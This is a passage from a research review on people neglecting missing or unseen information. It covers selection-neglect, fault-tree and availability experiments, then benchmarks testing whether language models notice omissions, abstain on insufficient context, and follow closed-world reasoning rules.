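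Some neglect remained after the hint, which Enke takes as a sign that some participants also struggled with the logic of selection. They could probably do the arithmetic, since almost 80% of participants in earlier groups correctly answered a separate question about the average to expect from numbers that were all above 100, or all below it.

Enke has found the main result in more than one experiment. A new group of participants who did the original task had a mean neglect of 0.50. In a harder version with 15 draws, which Enke reported in 2017, some people fully corrected for what they had not seen, while many ignored it.

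### When people do not know how the evidence was selected

Enke's participants knew exactly how the program chose what to show them, whereas newspaper readers and social media users seldom know how their information is selected. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much participants knew about the selection.

Each participant had an urn of 100 red and blue balls and had to guess whether 10, 40 or 60 of them were red. All three numbers were equally likely. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw. It showed the participant every red ball it drew, but showed each blue ball with a probability of only 10%.

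This rule makes every urn look redder than it is. With only 10 red balls in the urn, a round produces on average 0.5 red balls and 4.5 blue ones. All the red balls appear, but an average of only 0.45 blue balls do, so about half of the visible balls are red. With 60 red balls in the urn, the share is about 94%. Anyone who treats the visible balls as representative will usually guess 60.

López-Pérez and colleagues ran three groups of 62 students. A computer drew five balls and showed the students only some of them. The first group knew the full rule, including how the computer chose which balls to show. The second knew that the computer drew five balls and showed only some, but not how it chose them. The third did not know that it withheld any.

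| What participants knew | Share of guesses that were 60 | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 31% | 38.2 |
| That some balls were missing, but not the rule | 53% | 46.0 |
| Neither | 57% | 48.0 |

The correct answer was 60 a third of the time, and the group that knew the full rule guessed it about that often. The other two groups guessed it far too often. Knowing that some balls were missing made little difference, since the gap between these two groups was not statistically significant.

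It did not reduce confidence either. All three groups were about equally sure of their guesses, and they became surer over the rounds even as the evidence of a slanted selection grew. No urn contained more than 60 red balls, yet many participants were seeing almost only red balls. This result is somewhat weaker than the one about guesses because the students earned nothing for stating their confidence accurately.

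Participants who were told that the computer withheld balls almost certainly knew that it did. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the selection rule find it too hard to reason about all the possible rules, so they proceed as if there were none. If so, their error would be a failure to correct for the withheld balls.

Small corrections for the missing balls did not explain the guesses well. López-Pérez and colleagues calculated what participants would have guessed if they had mentally added one, two or three blue balls to each round. In the group that knew balls were missing, these rules matched 51%, 44% and 39% of guesses. Taking the visible balls at face value matched 59%, and random guessing would match about a third.

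Training in statistics made no consistent difference, but students who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking followed the face-value rule more often. This fits poorly with the idea that WYSIATI occurs only in quick, automatic thinking. Careful people may also take visible evidence at face value because they have no better rule.

These guesses are harder to call errors than those in Enke's study. People who didn't know the rule couldn't calculate how many blue balls were missing, so no single guess was provably right. Their confidence is harder to defend than their guesses, because they were as sure as the people who knew the rule.

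The group that knew the rule corrected for it, but many of Enke's participants did not, even though they also knew the rule. López-Pérez and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of the calculation. Their participants only had to divide the number of red balls by the number of draws, while Enke's had to average a mixture of visible and missing values. Enke also found that harder arithmetic increased neglect, so knowing the rule seems to be enough only when applying it is easy.

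Financial advertising is a more realistic case. Investment companies tend to advertise their best-performing funds. López-Pérez and colleagues report that Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer found in 2009 that both experts and novices responded to such advertisements as if the companies had not picked the funds for their results. Koehler and Mercer favor the explanation that people do not think about selection unless prompted.

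### Causes missing from a diagram

A missing branch in a fault tree can lead to the same mistake. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a few general headings that branch into specific causes. Engineers use these trees to estimate how likely an accident is, so the estimate may omit any cause that nobody has drawn.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree. They showed students a tree of reasons a car might not start. The full version had headings for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading.

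Other students saw a tree with three of the six headings removed. If they had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved the share of those three headings to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results, including those for professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

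| Group and missing headings | "All other", full tree | "All other", expected after removal | "All other", actual | Part of the missing share that moved to "all other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

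Most of the removed headings' share went to the headings still visible. Among students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the starting, ignition and mischief headings were removed.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. However, the last column shows that mechanics moved about two and a half times as much of the missing share as students who saw the same shortened tree. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, and they still moved less than half of the missing share.

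The instructions warned participants that the headings "probably don't cover all possibilities", and participants had a place to put whatever they thought was missing. They must also have known the causes, since students who saw the ignition system listed gave it a substantial share, and a mechanic certainly knows that ignition systems fail. The fault tree is therefore a good example of WYSIATI in the strict sense, because people knew the relevant causes but did not think of them when they were not listed.

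Vague headings may explain some of the effect, since a person who thinks of a faulty starter might count it under "battery". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, attribute the shortfall both to this ambiguity and to people not thinking of some causes.

This result has replicated better than most in this area. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found it again in a second study with students, and Russo and Kolzow were still investigating its causes 16 years later. More worryingly, the students who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start, so leaving out causes made the whole system seem more reliable.

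### Learning from what is absent

People also have trouble with absences when all the evidence is in view. The feature-positive effect is the tendency to learn more easily from presence than from absence. The psychologists H. M. Jenkins and R. S. Sainsbury demonstrated it with pigeons around 1970. The birds had to tell apart two displays that differed by a single mark, and they learned much more easily when the mark was on the display that led to food than when it was on the other.

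Joseph Newman, William Wolff and Eliot Hearst reported the same effect in adults in 1980. People who had to work out what distinguished "good" items from the rest did better when only the good items had a certain feature than when only the other items had it. The two tasks are logically equivalent, because in both a single feature separates the two kinds of item.

This suggests one reason why people easily overlook missing information, although it is not WYSIATI, since nothing is hidden from the learner. A feature that is present gives people something to notice and test, but they can notice an absence only if they already have some idea of what could have been there.

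Consumer researchers, notably Frank Kardes and David Sanbonmatsu, study a related tendency they call omission neglect. If an advertisement describes a camera's lens and weight but not its battery life, shoppers often form a firm opinion of the camera without allowing for the missing detail. They are more likely to notice the omission if they compare the camera with one whose battery life is listed.

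When people notice that information about a product is missing, they may count the gap against it. Brenner and colleagues cite several studies which suggest that people implicitly give a missing attribute a below-average value, and so favor a fully described option over a partly described one. This is compatible with the earlier finding if that finding concerns omissions that people overlook.

People may not be suspicious enough even when someone's silence gives them reason to be. López-Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in which one player could reveal or withhold a number that the other had to estimate. Players tended to withhold low numbers, and those who received no number guessed too high. They had to respond to the silence itself, so the error looks more like correcting too little than failing to notice that the number was missing.

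### Knowing about a gap and thinking about it

In most of these experiments, people knew they were missing information. But people can know that a lawsuit has another side without thinking about what that side's lawyer would argue.

This distinction may explain why only some warnings worked. Brenner and colleagues reminded students at every case that the jury had more information than they did, but the students still leaned towards the side they had read. Asking them to rate the missing side reduced the lean by more than half. To give that rating, students had to form an opinion about the missing arguments, not just know that they existed.

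Enke's hint only told people to pay attention to the withheld numbers, but they knew the rule and could easily estimate them. In the urn experiment, the students who knew that balls were missing had no rule for estimating how many were blue, and the knowledge hardly changed their guesses. These comparisons are between different tasks, so they are suggestive at best. No experiment in this section varied both whether people received a reminder and whether they had the means to act on it.

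## Experiments on judging by what comes easily to mind

People answering a question from memory recall only part of what they know, even though nobody is withholding evidence from them. If that part is unrepresentative, their answer may be wrong. The best-known experiments on this are about availability, which means judging how frequent something is by how easily it is recalled. Some have replicated much better than others.

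### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words that start with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, such as "ask". All five letters are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of them. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third.

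In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly said that the list had more names of the sex with the famous names. If fame had no effect, only about half would be expected to get this wrong, because a difference of one name is too small to notice. Other listeners tried to write the names down, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

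In 2016 a replication project gave Tversky and Kahneman's letter task to about 3,000 people, and whether the result replicated depends on the measure used. Only 52% of people chose first place for most of the letters, compared with 69% in the original study and about 50% expected from guessing. People's numerical estimates showed a clearer bias towards first place, of about half a standard deviation. The two measures could differ because people who favored first place did so by wider margins.

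### How easy recall feels

Listeners in the famous-names experiment may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, or they may have recalled more of them and judged from that lopsided sample. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) designed a task in which these two explanations predict opposite results.

In one experiment, students in Germany described either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, and then rated their own assertiveness. Most people can think of six examples fairly easily but struggle to find twelve. Listing twelve should therefore have made students feel more assertive if they judged by the content of their memories, but less assertive if they judged by how recall felt, because they would take the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive. Other students did the same task with occasions when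 they had been unassertive.

In a later version, students listened to meditation music while they wrote. The experimenters told them that the music made it easier to recall either assertive or insecure moments. This gave some students another explanation for how easy or hard the task felt, and so a reason to disregard the feeling. The table gives average ratings on a 10-point scale for the first experiment and a 9-point scale for the one with music. Higher ratings mean more assertive.

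| Experiment and type of example | After 6 examples | After 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, assertive | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| First experiment, unassertive | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Music did not explain the feeling, assertive | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Music did not explain the feeling, unassertive | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Music explained the feeling, assertive | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Music explained the feeling, unassertive | 5.1 | 4.0 |

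Students who recalled more examples of their own assertiveness felt less assertive, but the pattern reversed when they could blame the music for the difficulty of recall. This is what one would expect if they were using ease of recall as evidence of how assertive they were. But each average in the table comes from only nine or ten students, and the result of the first experiment was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

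Larger studies have not found the effect. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (Replication Index, 2021) describes a failed replication with 1,325 people from a nationally representative sample. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) also failed to replicate it with 661 people. In three of their four studies on ease of retrieval, asking for more examples made the task feel harder but did not change the judgments that followed.

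The wider literature offers less support than it first appears to. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which shrank by up to a third when they allowed for journals' preference for positive results. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. When Replication Index reanalyzed the same data and gave larger studies more weight, the corrected average was practically zero. In a newer collection of 128 published tests, 83% were significant, but the pattern of results implied that only about 8% would have been if researchers had published every test they ran.

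The two large failures fit the reanalysis better, so the effect on assertiveness is probably tiny or absent. There may be a real effect on judgments about which people have little settled knowledge, such as how expensive a shop is, but nobody has confirmed this in a large preregistered study.

That leaves the simpler explanation, that people judge from the instances they recall. The psychologist Shelley Taylor remarked in 1982 that this would make availability rather trivial, since judgments always rest on what comes to mind. For missing information, though, it is the more important explanation, because whatever people fail to recall would then have no effect on their judgment.

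### Deaths in the news

In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues published a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Slovic and colleagues, who worked on the study, report that participants could roughly tell common causes from rare ones. But participants thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide was about as common as death from a stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many people.

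People were often very sure of such mistakes. In a follow-up study, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 in favor of the false claim that homicides outnumber suicides.

News coverage is one possible explanation. Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. With the true death rates held constant, the correlation between how heavily a paper covered a cause of death and how common people thought it was came to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. If people recall mostly what they have read about, deaths that go unreported will seem rare. Slovic and colleagues cautioned that the influence might also run the other way, with newspapers printing what their readers already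 think important.

The study became a textbook example of availability, although it never tested statistically whether people overestimated dramatic deaths more than quiet ones. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) tested this and added two later data sets, one from Germany (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) and one from Switzerland. Pachur ranked the causes of death by true frequency, media coverage and people's estimates, and compared the rankings.

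The media gave dramatic deaths too much prominence in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same bias only in the original American data. Across the three data sets combined, the results were five to seven times as likely if people's estimates did not have this bias as if they did. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their family and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did.

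Rankings miss some errors, because someone who vastly overstates the number of tornado deaths can still rank tornadoes correctly. The German and Swiss studies were also small, with 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur worked on both. Still, news coverage seems to shape people's estimates less than the textbooks suggest, perhaps because people discount memories that they know came from the news. Language models have no acquaintances to draw on instead, and their recall depends on how often things appear in text.

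### Causes that do not come to mind

Availability bears most directly on missing information in the fault-tree experiments, where people who saw a diagram with branches removed gave too little weight to "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations for this:

- **Availability:** people do not think of causes that the diagram leaves out.
- **Ambiguity:** people think of these causes but count them under a heading that is still visible.
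- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the diagram included every cause that matters.

If credibility were the explanation, the low estimates might be as defensible as ruling out a train that the timetable doesn't list.

To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the diagram was. They also observed separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them under headings. Availability and ambiguity both contributed to the low estimates, but credibility did not, even though participants had clear ideas about what a credible diagram should look like. Participants therefore did not give low estimates because they had decided to trust the diagram as complete.

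Past experience can also limit what people think of. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people responsible for property on flood plains treated recent floods as roughly the worst they needed to worry about. Kates attributed much of the difficulty in improving flood control to people's inability to picture floods that had never happened.

### When recall is a good guide

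Tversky and Kahneman accepted that availability is a generally useful clue, because frequent events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics go further. They point to many experiments in which people judged frequencies well, and argue that some famous errors come from unrepresentative questions.

The letters in Tversky and Kahneman's task favored their hypothesis. Of the 20 consonants in English, 12 are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, and all five letters in the task came from the other eight. Someone who knew only that most consonants are more common in first position would get all five wrong, even without relying on availability. The 2016 replication used the same five letters, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

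Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, ran a fairer test in German, using 13 letters that included vowels. They asked about the first and second place in a word, and began by measuring how easily such words came to mind. For every letter, students typically wrote down at least as many words in ten seconds with the letter in first place as in second. A second group, timed on how quickly they produced a single word, was also faster with first place for every letter.

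If people judged by availability, they would therefore not judge any letter to be more common in second place. The rival hypothesis was that people keep rough track of letters as they read, but their estimates are too close to the middle of the range. If so, they should estimate a low first-place share for C, which comes first in only 10% of the German words that have it in first or second place, and a high share for G, which comes first in 99%. In three studies, people's estimates generally followed the true proportions, but were too high for the low proportions and too low for the high ones.

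The same tendency towards the middle could explain part of the causes-of-death result. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, as they would if their memory for frequencies were imprecise but unbiased. It is also sensible to judge by deaths among one's own acquaintances, because in Pachur's data these matched the true ranking of causes somewhat better than media coverage did.

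The critics' account is less able to explain the results with famous names, since an unbiased memory for frequency should have produced errors in both directions. It also has trouble explaining the fault-tree results, because deleting a heading from a diagram should not change people's estimates so much if they are consulting a stored record of how often ignition systems fail. Recall seems to be a good guide when people have encountered a fair sample of cases and can remember it, but a poor one when fame or the layout of a page determines what they think of.

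### Why extreme outcomes might deserve extra recall

In 2018 Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu defended biased recall. They argued that people often have time to consider only a few possible outcomes before they act, and that recalling outcomes in proportion to how often they occur would be a poor use of that time.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and otherwise causes no loss, so its expected loss is 10. A person who averages five outcomes that come to mind at their true frequencies will miss the disaster 95% of the time and estimate the loss as zero. The rest of the time, the estimate will be at least 200.

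Lieder and colleagues proposed that people recall an outcome *o* in proportion to

*p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*) − *ū*|,

where *p*(*o*) is its probability, *u*(*o*) is how good or bad it is, and *ū* is the average over all outcomes. In the example, this gives the disaster a weight of 0.01 × 990 and the ordinary outcome a weight of 0.99 × 10. Both come to 9.9, so the disaster makes up half of what the person recalls, which is 50 times its true share. If the person corrects for this by counting each recalled disaster as a loss of 20 instead of 1,000, the average of five recalled outcomes always falls between 0 and 20. The typical error drops from about 45 to about 4.5.

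The drawback is that disasters come to mind far more often than they happen. Anyone who estimates their frequency from recall and corrects too little will overestimate it. On this account, overestimation should grow with the stakes, whereas availability also allows for overestimating things that are memorable for other reasons.

The experiments so far hardly test that prediction. People had nothing at stake when they judged the lists of names, and fame alone was enough to mislead them. The causes of death all have the same outcome, so the theory gives no clear reason to recall a tornado more readily than diabetes. Pachur also found that people did not recall dramatic deaths among their acquaintances disproportionately often. The theory is more plausible for decisions such as whether to insure a house, where a rare outcome matters far more than the common ones. Even there, recalling disasters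 more readily helps only with those a person can already imagine, not with the unprecedented floods that worried Kates.

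## Tests of language models on missing information

Researchers can control exactly what a language model has in its context, which they can't do with a person's memory. They have used this control to test whether models notice missing information, whether they answer when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and whether they can apply a rule about what an absence means. In some tests models fill gaps too freely, and in others they don't draw conclusions that the record supports.

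### Spotting removed lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest case, in which a model gets a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents are poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). A short conventional program could do the task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

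Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of listed lines that really were missing) and recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model could get perfect recall just by copying out an entire poem. Only a tenth of the lines it listed would be missing, so its precision would be 10% and its F1 would be 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1, or about 18%.

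Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 14 models, averaging 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. Both wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering. GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on code changes, the hardest type of document.

Models were much better at finding added lines than at noticing removed ones. Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems and code changes, at the same rate at which they had removed lines. The three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores on removed lines were about 57 points lower on average. Part of that gap could come from the inserted text, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a computer program.

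Models scored much higher when the shortened copy had a marker wherever a line was missing. With a marker reading "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. Across three models and two kinds of marker, the average relative increase was 35.7%. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle because a gap contains no text for them to process. But a marker also does part of the task for the model by showing it where to look in the original.

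Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem in practice, where people often need to find a single omission.

The 2025 scores are now mostly outdated. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making AI tests easier to repeat, reran most of the benchmark with a later model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The table compares that model's F1 scores with those of the two models that scored best in 2025.

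| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (2026 rerun) | 98.6% | 100% | 44.7% |

Claude 4 Sonnet scored low on code changes because it reported too many lines as missing. It found 99.9% of the missing lines, but only 28.8% of the lines it listed were missing. It listed an average of 13 lines per document, when fewer than 4 had been removed. With a more general instruction, it listed 26, and its F1 fell to 23.4%.

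The rerun is not directly comparable with the 2025 test. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 71.3% on a first attempt, with all the documents pooled, and 96.1% after the researchers split the work into smaller batches, checked the output and repeated the batches that had gone wrong.

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, gave the same kind of task to newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, using legal contracts, code changes and maths problems. They describe the task as still "far from ceiling". In their insertion test, the added lines imitated the rest of the document, but models still found them more easily than missing lines. The Harry Potter lines are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap in the earlier study. The models tested were all at least a generation old by December 2026, so the strongest current ones may do better.

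People also find it harder to learn from something's absence than from its presence, as the feature-positive effect shows. But Fu and colleagues think models fail for different reasons than people do. They point out that models outperform people at finding one odd sentence in an enormous text, yet fail at a comparison that looks just as simple. Their argument rests on this contrast rather than on a test of people.

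AbsenceBench does not test for WYSIATI, because its prompt warns the model that lines may be missing and supplies the full original. A model could score 100% and still not look for gaps when nobody asks it to. Fu and colleagues similarly say that solving the benchmark would not prove that a model handles omissions well.

### Finding omissions without a complete copy

A reviewer who sees only the shortened version has to work out what is missing, as people did with the shortened fault trees. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this with lists of acceptable answers, such as the synonyms of a word. When two members of a list were missing, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time. This was not because they were reluctant to add items, since they also suggested about 1.1 additions for each list that needed none.

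A frontier model's apparent advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for false alarms. On lists whose full membership was known, the model was no more likely to find a missing member than to suggest the same addition to a complete list. On synonym lists, it added wrong words more often than it recovered missing ones. It reliably spotted entries that did not belong. More capable models were more likely to add items, but no better at finding what was missing.

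This resembles the human results on recall more than it resembles WYSIATI. The models searched for missing members but did not produce the right ones.

More reasoning has a similarly mixed effect in *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), where models judged whether news previews, each an image and a headline, misled readers by leaving something out. Standard models missed many misleading previews. Reasoning models caught more of them but also flagged more harmless ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking clinical notes are also worse at detecting omissions than additions.

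### Answering from a page that does not settle the question

Noticing that information is missing matters mainly because it can change what a model does next. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents the system fetches. If the documents lack the answer, the model can abstain, search further or guess.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated cases where the documents gave sufficient context from cases where they did not. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient on its own, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

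The larger models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did well when the context was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

Leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from facts learned in training, but models still got some questions right after Joren and colleagues excluded those that a model could answer without any documents. Incomplete documents can therefore help, and a model that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would lose many correct answers.

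Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, studied one kind of incomplete evidence in more detail. In one example, someone asks which disease the drug lovastatin treats, and the expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia. The system finds a page that is accurate and on topic but gives only the broader category, hyperlipidemia, which does not identify the specific disease.

Models chose one of five diseases or "Not enough information to tell". The wrong diseases were close relatives of the right one, so knowing the category did little to narrow the choice. Some questions came with a category page like the one for lovastatin. Others came with a "silent" page, which described the drug but gave neither the disease nor its category. For each kind of page, the table shows the share of questions on which three small models abstained and the share they answered wrongly.

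| Model | Abstained, silent page | Abstained, category page | Wrong, silent page | Wrong, category page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 2.5% | 18.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 24.4% | 44.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 26.5% |

All three abstained far less when the page gave a category. But the two kinds of page came with different questions, and some questions tempt a model to guess even without a page. Rayeed and colleagues therefore also measured abstention with no page at all, and calculated

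Δ = (category page − no page) − (silent page − no page),

where each term is a rate of abstention, and each bracket compares the same questions with and without their page. For Qwen2.5-7B this gives

(55.3 − 32.1) − (83.8 − 59.4) ≈ −1 point.

The drop from 83.8% to 55.3% is almost no evidence about the effect of the page, because Qwen2.5-7B already guessed much more often on the category questions before it was given any page.

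The other two models do show an effect. Averaged over all three, a silent page raised abstention by 28.5 points and a category page raised it by only 14.7, so Δ is −13.8 points. Slightly more than half of the extra answers were wrong.

Rayeed and colleagues got better evidence by using the same questions throughout. They took 130 pages that named the disease and edited each one in two ways. One version replaced the name with the category, and the other deleted every sentence that contained the name. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 70.0% of questions after the deletion and 43.8% after the replacement. The corresponding rates were 56.2% and 40.8% for Granite, and 18.5% and 7.7% for OLMo 2.

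The average drop was 17.4 points, while wrong answers rose by 5.1 points. The other 12.3 points must have been extra correct answers, so on these questions the category led to more correct guesses than wrong ones. The models had probably learned something about these drugs in training. As with deleting the table, whether the guesses were worth making depends on how much harm an error could do, and a wrong answer about a drug can be harmful.

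In a second test, on which species eat, infect or pollinate which others, the extra answers were much less accurate. The models again abstained about 14 points less often than expected from the results on silent pages, but wrong answers accounted for 11.6 of those points. When the models answered from a page that gave only a broad category, they were right 22–28% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options.

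The models were also confident when they were wrong. In the drug test, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave their wrong choices on category pages an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the page listed only "pneumonia", and all five models in the study picked a specific bacterial pneumonia. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was no more accurate on category pages than the 7-billion-parameter version. Rayeed and colleagues did not test larger models.

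Telling the models to abstain when a page gave only a broad category raised abstention on those pages by 15.2 points. It also raised abstention by 14.0 points on pages with no information about the disease and by 9.1 points on pages that named it. The instruction made the models more cautious in general but did not help them distinguish a category from an answer.

### Comparison with people who read one side

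The students who read one side of a lawsuit also had accurate, relevant material that did not settle the matter, and they were at least as confident as students who had read both sides. In both studies, relevant evidence seems to have raised confidence more than it should have.

The models were more sensitive than the students to missing information in one respect. When Rayeed and colleagues replaced the name of a disease, which was the exact answer, with its category, the models' abstention rate rose by 11.5 points on average. Students who read only one side of a lawsuit were no less sure than those who read both.

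The missing information also differs. A lawyer's arguments favor one side, and the students' guesses leaned that way. A disease category favors none of its members, so a model that answers from it is too specific rather than one-sided. Every question also offered the models the option "Not enough information to tell", while the students could express doubt only by giving a wider range.

### Material that covers part of a question

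Documents often answer only some parts of a question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) studied this in a small pilot with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model played an adviser and answered three-part questions, with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts.

Some of the material could easily lead a model to a wrong conclusion. One example included the rules that an immigrant to the UK must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to healthcare as the main applicant, but not what the surcharge pays for. A model might conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family, but nothing in the material supports that.

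Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material left out, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any part it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, respectively.

The first pair of figures is therefore a poor measure of what the models can do. The models had received reference material without being told to keep to it, and a person given the same material might also add what they already knew. Mohammadi also counted a claim as unsupported even if it was true, so the 71% figure is not an error rate.

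After the instruction, the most common remaining fault was overstating the material. The models turned a note that many job sites prohibit bots into a flat "no", and a test score that most courses require into the score that a student needs. These answers are hard to grade, and the results depended on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the two models were marked as adding unsupported claims to 2% and 8% of the parts that the material did cover. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures for the same answers were 17% and 19%. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Llama 3.1 8B under the first judge but not under the second.

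The pilot has only 30 cases, all written by one person, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the choice of judge doesn't explain the drop from 71% to 0%, since the percentage also fell from 85% to 2% with the stronger judge.

An instruction worked here but not in the drug test, perhaps because checking whether the material mentions English test scores at all is easier than recognising that "pneumonia" is not specific enough. A study by Yohanes Setiawan, which Mohammadi cites, similarly found that telling small models to abstain works when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading.

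Results for stronger models are more mixed. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark paper by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Other evidence also suggests that longer reasoning does not reliably help. It improved scores on AbsenceBench by only 7.9% on average, and Tong and colleagues found that it helped GPT-5.2 but not Gemini 3.0 Flash.

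In most of these tests, a model that answers without evidence may know the answer from training. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, avoided this problem by writing questions about invented companies, products and people. To test abstention, they removed every document that contained the answer. No model scored above 90% overall, but that score combines abstention with other skills, such as reading tables.

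When the reference material listed no English test, the models in the pilot filled the gap with a score from elsewhere. An adviser using closed-world reasoning would instead have treated the material as complete and concluded that the student needed no test. A model that picks a particular kind of pneumonia likewise has not assumed that the page contains everything. These errors resemble WYSIATI in their confidence, since the models gave specific answers with little sign that part of the evidence was missing.

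### Following a stated rule about absences

Belardinelli and colleagues test whether models can do closed-world reasoning correctly when told which rule to use. Their benchmark, ClosureBench, has 320 scenarios from areas such as hospital access, procurement and software deployment. Each scenario comes in three versions with identical facts, one for each of the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world rules. The local closed-world version also lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete. The model answers "true", "false" or "unknown".

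One scenario is a fuller version of the deployment example:

- **Fact:** Service F passed its unit tests.
- **Rule:** A service may deploy if it passed its unit tests and has approval.
- **Question:** May Service F deploy?

The record contains nothing about approval, so the model cannot derive that Service F may deploy. The answer is "unknown" under the open-world rule and "false" under the closed-world rule. In the local version, the answer is "false" because the list of complete facts includes which services may deploy. If the list left that out, the answer would be "unknown".

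In 128 of the scenarios, the facts alone determine the answer, whichever rule applies. Including these scenarios makes the overall score misleading, because a program that ignored the rules and always treated the record as incomplete would still score 70%. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore look mainly at the other 192, where the rule can change the answer, and count a scenario as correct only if the model gets all three versions right. A program that ignored the rules would score zero on this measure.

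The table gives the results for six models. The last two columns include only the local closed-world versions, where the model has to check whether the list covers the fact in question.

| Model | Overall | All three versions right | Correct when the list covers the fact ("false") | Correct when it does not ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
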